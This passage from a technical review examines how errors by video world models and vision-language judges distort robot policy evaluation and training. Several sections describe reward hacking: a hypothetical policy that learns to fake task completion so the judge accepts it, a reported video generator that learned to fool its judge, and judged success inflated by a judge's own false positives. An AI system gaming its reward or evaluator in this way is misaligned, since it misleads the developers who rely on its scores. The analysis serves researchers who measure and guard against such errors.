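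The comparison of failure sources also favours the altered demonstrations. Xu and colleagues made the 484 test failures with the same six kinds of alteration, so only one of the two models had trained on failures like those in the test. A fairer comparison would also test both models on new failures from a policy's own attempts, because a developer evaluating a policy needs the world model to predict those failures.

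### Lower optimism can mean worse predictions

A world model that showed every attempt failing would have no optimism bias, but it would be useless, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often their models predicted failure for attempts that had succeeded. LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10 are two of their task sets, and only LIBERO-Goal supplied altered attempts for training. The balanced accuracy in the last column can be calculated from the two error rates.

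| Task set and training | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, original data | 79.5% | 31.0% | 0.45 |
| LIBERO-Goal, CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.66 |
| LIBERO-10, original data | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.49 |
| LIBERO-10, CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.49 |

On LIBERO-10, the model gave almost every attempt a low value, which kept its optimism rate at just 2.5% but made its predictions no better than chance. On LIBERO-Goal, CureWM improved the predictions overall but also made them more pessimistic. Among successful attempts with a tilted wrist, the share predicted to fail rose from 35% to 68%.

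Wrong labels can also make optimism look low. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, from 16.9% with correct labels. But the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.147, which means the model had partly learned to predict failure for everything.

DreamTrue showed fewer real failures as successes than Ctrl-World did, and it correctly showed slightly more of the real successes, so a general tendency to show failure can't explain why it produced fewer false successes.

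### The right success rate with the wrong failures

A world model that gets success rates roughly right may still show policies failing in the wrong way. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, both in the simulator and in seven world models. Two AI models labelled the outcomes of the generated videos, and an expert settled their disagreements. Experts then labelled the kind of error that caused each failure and the stage of the task at which it occurred.

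The world model DW05 was best at reproducing differences between policies in success rate, with an average correlation of 0.597, but its correlation was only 0.052 for differences in how often policies failed at each stage. Randomness in the simulator can't explain this, because running the simulator a second time gave correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for stages.

In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its simulator attempts. In DreamDojo, it failed to grasp the block in only 6% of attempts, but it failed while placing it in 46%, compared with 16% in the simulator. The world model may have shown missed grasps as successful, so the policy continued and failed later. A developer would then conclude that the policy needs practice at placing blocks.

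Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes where the simulator's success rate differed by at least 30 points, then measured the rates again with new random seeds. The seven world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons.

Optimism bias, in which generated video shows real failures as successes, raises the estimated success rate for a harder scene. Showing real successes as failures lowers the estimate for an easier scene. Both errors make the drop in success between the two scenes look smaller than it is. With Ctrl-World's error rates from the DreamTrue test, a real drop from 100% to 0% would appear as a drop from 86% to 18%.

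The results near these boundaries can be much worse than that. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Two world models, neither of them Ctrl-World, showed a fall of 20 points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement. The policy reacted to generated images in this test, so it may have chosen different actions than in the simulator. Even so, an average error rate from ordinary attempts is weak evidence of how well a world model predicts cases where a small change decides the outcome.

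## What judge errors do to policy rankings and to training

Most studies test the world model and the judge together. Researchers measure several policies' success rates on a robot or in a simulator, estimate the same rates from generated video, and report how well the two sets of numbers agree. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) names two measures of agreement in current use, Pearson correlation and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Good scores on both mean that the estimates can rank those policies, but the judge may still often be wrong.

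### A perfect ranking from a poor judge

Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate, $t$ the judge's recall against the real outcome, and $f$ the share of real failures that it accepts. The estimated success rate is then

$$m = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every policy, this is a straight line in $p$. Pearson correlation measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line:

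$$r=\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Each $m_i-\bar m$ equals $(t-f)(p_i-\bar p)$, so $r$ is exactly 1 whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, however small the difference.

MMRV considers only the order of the policies. For each policy, it takes the worst misordering that involves that policy, measured by the gap in real success rates, and then averages over all $N$ policies:

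$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|p_i-p_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(m_i<m_j)\neq(p_i<p_j)\big]$$

If three policies really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, a judge with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$ would estimate their success rates at 32%, 50% and 68%. One verdict in five is wrong, but the correlation between estimated and true success rates is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A judge barely better than a coin toss, with $t=0.55$ and $f=0.45$, would give estimates of 47%, 50% and 53%, and the correlation would still be 1.

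With limited rollouts, the poor judge does worse, because chance can easily reverse such small differences. At 200 rollouts per policy, it would put two neighbouring policies in the wrong order about 27% of the time. The number of rollouts needed to separate two policies grows roughly as $1/(t-f)^2$, so even the judge with $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$ needs nearly three times as many as a perfect judge.

Because $t$ and $f$ are measured against the real outcome, they include the world model's errors, such as its optimism bias, as well as the judge's. We can't tell from a high correlation how much of the error comes from each model.

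### When error rates differ between policies

The straight line depends on $f$ being the same for every policy. Suppose the weakest of the three policies often stops with the gripper closed just beside the object, and the judge accepts half of that policy's failures instead of a fifth.

| Real success rate | Estimate if $f=0.2$ for all | Estimate if $f=0.5$ for the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 56% |
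| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| MMRV | 0 | 0.20 |

The weakest policy now ranks above the middle one. In this example, the order reverses once $f$ for the weakest policy exceeds 0.425.

Some differences in $f$ do not change the ranking. If stronger policies fail closer to success, the judge probably accepts more of their failures, which raises the estimates of policies that already rank high. The ranking is at risk when a weak policy's failures happen to look like successes. Policies from one training run may well fail in similar ways, so this is less likely when comparing them than when comparing policies from different developers.

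The correlation also depends on how widely the policies' real success rates vary. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation would be about 0.97 when the real rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.53 when theirs is 5 points. Developers often have to choose between similar policies, and a correlation measured across very good and very bad ones doesn't help them much with that choice.

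### Replacing the judge with people

Tseng and colleagues estimated the success rates of eight policies per task, once from Gemini's verdicts and once from their human labels, and compared both sets of estimates with the simulator's success rates.

| Task | Pearson, human labels | Pearson, Gemini labels | MMRV, human labels | MMRV, Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
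| Can | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| Square | 0.849 | 0.810 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Tool Hang | 0.833 | 0.790 | 0.217 | 0.222 |

On Tool Hang, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with people on about a third of the rollouts, but the correlation fell only from 0.833 to 0.790 and the MMRV hardly changed. The straight line predicts this result if a judge's error rates are similar across policies.

Even with human labels, the MMRV on Tool Hang is 0.217, which means that a policy's worst misordering is, on average, with one whose real success rate differs by almost 22 points. Most of that error must come from the generated videos or from chance, not from the judge. The world model's training data made a much larger difference than the choice of judge. When Tseng and colleagues trained the model on human demonstrations alone, without recordings of policies, the correlation on Tool Hang fell to 0.502.

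The paper presents its pipeline as fully automatic, but its main table gives results from human labels for Can and Tool Hang and from Gemini labels for Lift. The correlation for Square, 0.847, matches neither set. The automatic pipeline therefore did somewhat worse on at least two tasks than the main table suggests. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only eight policies. The 95% interval for 0.833 runs from about 0.3 to 0.97.

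### Pelican-Sim's near-perfect correlation

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* reports a correlation of 0.994 between estimated and real success rates. The researchers used the same five policy checkpoints as in their test of the judge, each with 200 starting scenes. They varied how many rollouts from these tasks they used to adapt the world model, but kept the same judge, which was 91.4% accurate on generated video.

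| Rollouts used for adaptation | Pearson | MMRV | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.902 | 0.162 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.074 | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 0.976 | 0 | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 0.989 | 0 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0 | 2.4 points |

Since the judge didn't change, the improvement came from the videos. In the second row, with 100 rollouts, the correlation was 0.958 and only one pair of checkpoints was in the wrong order. But for the MMRV to be 0.074, their real success rates must have differed by 18.5 points, because $2\times0.185/5=0.074$. A developer who relied on the correlation could have chosen the much worse checkpoint of the two.

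An average error of 2.4 points is small, since two independent runs of 200 trials would typically differ by about four points for a policy that succeeds half the time. The researchers avoided much of that random variation by giving the world model the same scenes and actions as the simulator. But wrong verdicts may still have cancelled each other out.

The test was also easier than judging a new policy. All five policies came from a single training run, and the world model had been adapted on their rollouts. None of the policies had to react to generated images. The result shows that the pipeline can track a policy's progress during training, but a ranking of unrelated policies could be less accurate.

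### Which accepted rollouts are real successes

Errors that cancel in a success rate don't cancel when a developer keeps the accepted rollouts as training data. What matters then is the judge's precision against the real outcome:

$$P(S=1\mid V=1)=\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, and a judge has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. The judge accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 140 accepted rollouts, or 32%, are real successes, although the judge is right 90% of the time.

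| Real success rate | $t=0.9$, $f=0.1$ | $t=0.9$, $f=0.02$ | $t=0.5$, $f=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 70% | 57% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 96% |

The judge in the last column misses half the successes. For a weak policy, failures still make up a much smaller share of the rollouts it accepts than of those accepted by the judge with $f=0.1$. Guo and colleagues made the same kind of trade with their threshold of 0.8, missing more successes in order to accept fewer failures.

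Choosing one action sequence from several is a milder form of selection. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0*, choosing among ten candidates by the judge's scores raised success from 43.2% to 63.8%. In 68.1% of cases, at least one of the ten candidates would have succeeded, so the system chose a working candidate in almost 94% of the cases where one existed.

That share was 97.3% with two candidates, which suggests that having more candidates gives failures more chances to score highest. The source of the video also mattered, as success reached only 52.3% when the same judge scored videos from Ctrl-World. Part of that difference could be due to judge errors, because the judge was presumably not trained on Ctrl-World videos.

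### What a policy learns from wrong verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the judge's verdicts, and $f$ can change with it. For example, a policy might usually attempt the task and succeed in 5% of those attempts. If $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the attempts earn an average reward of 0.14. Occasionally, the policy instead stops with the gripper resting against the object. This never completes the task, but the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The behaviour is too rare at first to affect the judge's measured error rate much, but it earns about four times the reward, so training makes it more common. The average reward could rise from 0.14 towards 0.60 while real success falls towards zero.

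Group-based training can amplify false positives at low success rates. With groups of eight rollouts and the same 5% success rate and error rates, about 38% of groups would contain no real success but at least one accepted failure. Groups in which every verdict is the same don't change the policy, and many developers discard them. More than half of the remaining groups would reward only failures. If only one rollout in a group of eight is accepted, it gets a weight of about +2.5, so one false positive can strongly affect the update.

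In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge at every time step. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The frames came from a conventional simulator, not a world model, so this kind of failure doesn't require generated video. In a world model, a policy could exploit errors in the video as well as errors in the judge.

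Their measurements also explain why the nut task went so badly. On clips from demonstrations, the judge accepted 5.3% of those where the task was unfinished but only 0.6% of those where it was finished. Because $t$ is below $f$, the line slopes downwards, and the expected reward falls as the policy improves.

To reduce false positives, Gumbsch and colleagues had a second vision-language model rewrite the judge's instruction using three demonstrations. (The experiment described earlier on clips of a robot moving a can comes from this work.) They scored each version by

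$$\text{specificity} + 0.01\times\text{recall}$$

so one percentage point of specificity was worth as much as 100 points of recall. On a task where the robot fits a square nut over a rod, the rewritten instruction lowered the false-positive rate from 1.4% to zero, and recall from 33.3% to just 6.7%. Policies trained with it still did better than policies trained with the original instruction.

The zero comes from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so the rate on new attempts could be higher. Those demonstrations also contain unfinished attempts but no failed ones. Even so, the result supports the arithmetic's conclusion that a judge that misses most successes can be a better reward than one that accepts a few more failures. The method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. Training with the rewritten instruction matched training with a hand-written success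 criterion.

### Training the video generator against the judge

A policy trained in a fixed world model can only exploit errors the model already makes, but a video generator trained against the judge can learn to make new ones. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce videos of a ball moving through a maze. They compared a reward from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward that tracks the ball and checks its path against the correct one.

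| Training on regular mazes | Path exactly right | Ball reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Further training with the vision-language judge | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Further training with the correct path | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training the generator with the judge made it worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task. They report that the ball moved smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths, and that the judge gave these videos high scores. In one example, the judge gave full marks to a video with visible glitches and wrote that it had none.

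That explanation is plausible but not fully established, because the paper doesn't show the judge's reward during training. If the reward rose while accuracy fell, the generator was exploiting the judge, but if the reward stayed flat, the judge's scores may have been too noisy to learn from.

A generator could also raise its tracking reward by removing walls to make a maze easier, so Liu and colleagues based a fifth of the reward on keeping the background unchanged. This mostly worked, but on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the score for keeping the maze intact still fell from 94.1% to 73.0%.

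### How much the choice of reward matters

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* compared several ways of using the same judge to improve a policy. It tested the resulting policies with RoboTwin's task checker and averaged the results over five tasks and three training runs.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 62.7% |
| Imitating rollouts that the judge accepted | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final verdict | 68.5% |
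| Reinforcement learning, also using progress and visual validity | 75.4% |
| Reinforcement learning in RoboTwin with the true task checker | 83.8% |

In the fourth method, the judge scores successively longer portions of each rollout. The policy gets a reward for each increase in estimated progress and a penalty for each decrease, with less weight where the video looks invalid. It also gets a bonus for final success. If every frame were valid and early progress counted no more than late progress, the rewards and penalties would add up to the estimated progress at the end, so the policy couldn't gain by repeatedly lifting and dropping an object.

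This reward more than doubled the improvement, from 5.8 points to 12.7. The comparison doesn't show whether progress or validity was responsible. The last method replaced both the judge and the world model, so the remaining gap of 8.4 points can't be attributed to the judge's errors alone.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* changes the judge while keeping the world model fixed. The researchers trained their world model on one set of simulated tasks, then used it to train policies for four other sets. The policies began with one demonstration per task and an average success rate of 43.4%. The second column shows results for a world model with no data from the new tasks, and the third for one also trained on those demonstrations.

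| Judge | World model without the new tasks | World model with ten demonstrations per set |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations per set | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Robometer, trained on data that included these tasks | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, with a replay check | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Policies trained on the small classifier's judgments ended up worse than they began, because the classifier had too few training examples to recognise the varied and often imperfect rollouts that the world model produced. It accepted almost nothing at its original threshold of 0.9, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. Qwen3-VL, which had no training on these tasks, did about as well as the specialised Robometer.

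The replay check addresses hallucinated successes. When the judge accepts a rollout, the world model generates a second video from the same actions with different random noise. If the judge rejects the second video, the rollout has no effect on training. Suppose an action sequence that fails in reality appears as a success in 30% of videos, and the judge reads every video correctly. The check would catch 70% of those false successes. If the world model shows the success 95% of the time, the check would catch only 5%, so it helps with random errors but not with a consistent bias.

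The judges' accuracy on ordinary simulator video poorly predicted how well training worked. On LIBERO-Object, Qwen3-VL had 90.6% precision and 91.8% recall, but training with the replay check raised success only from 46.4% to 47.2%. On LIBERO-Goal, it had 61.1% precision and 24.5% recall, yet success rose from 52.2% to 60.2%. Robometer scored lower on the Goal videos, with 27.5% precision and 8.9% recall, but the policy trained with it reached 61.8% success.

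The Object result was due to the world model, which had never been trained on those objects and generated them badly. After the researchers adapted it with 500 rollouts from the new tasks, training with the same judge raised success on Object to 79.8%. The Goal result is harder to explain. Each success rate comes from 500 test attempts, so a gain of eight or more points is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, though a second training run might have given a different result.

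### Gains on real robots

Training with an imperfect judge can still improve a robot's policy. Sharma and colleagues used only GPT-4o's verdicts as the reward and tested their policies on a real robot arm.

| Task | Before | Imitating accepted rollouts | Reinforcement learning in the world model | Reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 58% | 34% |
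| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 62% | 74% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 78% | 40% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29.3% | 67.5% | 45.0% |

None of the four tasks was in the world model's training set, while the conventional simulator included copies of all four. The simulator could measure progress exactly, but the policy trained in it did worse on three of the tasks than the policy trained in the world model. Images that look more like the real scene may have mattered more than an error-free reward, although the two methods also used different kinds of reward.

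The policy's starting ability may have protected it from the judge's errors. In the world model, GPT-4o judged the original policy successful in 58% of attempts on a related set of tasks. If its real success rate there was near one half, even a judge with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ would be right about roughly 90% of the rollouts it accepted. If the policy started at 5%, the same judge would be right about only a third of them.

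Imitating accepted rollouts hardly helped on average, although a vision-language model selected them too. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable than reinforcement learning to hallucinations and wrong verdicts. It also does not use the rejected rollouts, whereas reinforcement learning makes the actions in them less likely. The difference between the two methods was much smaller in *Pelican-Sim 1.0*, at 1.5 points when both used only final verdicts.

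*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* reports a second improvement on a real robot. After three demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 60 of 120 attempts at four tasks. After training in the world model with Qwen3-VL as the judge, it succeeded in 86 of 120, a gain of about 22 percentage points with a margin of error of 12.

### Testing a policy with the judge that trained it

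These real-robot tests are more convincing than results from inside the world model. Sharma and colleagues also compared versions of their policy inside the world model, and the judged success rate rose from 58% to 74% after training, and to 81% with more varied instructions. But the policies had trained in that same world model with the same judge, so part of the increase could come from rollouts that the judge wrongly accepts.

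For example, a policy might succeed half the time both before and after training. If training raises $f$ from 0.1 to 0.4 while $t$ stays at 0.9, the estimated success rate rises from 50% to 65% with no real improvement. A different judge would give some protection, unless it accepts the same failures.

People can detect this problem with a small number of labels. If they identified 100 generated rollouts that show failure before training and another 100 after it, an increase in the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 40% would be obvious. To find out whether the world model also shows more real failures as successes, researchers would have to run the same actions on the robot.
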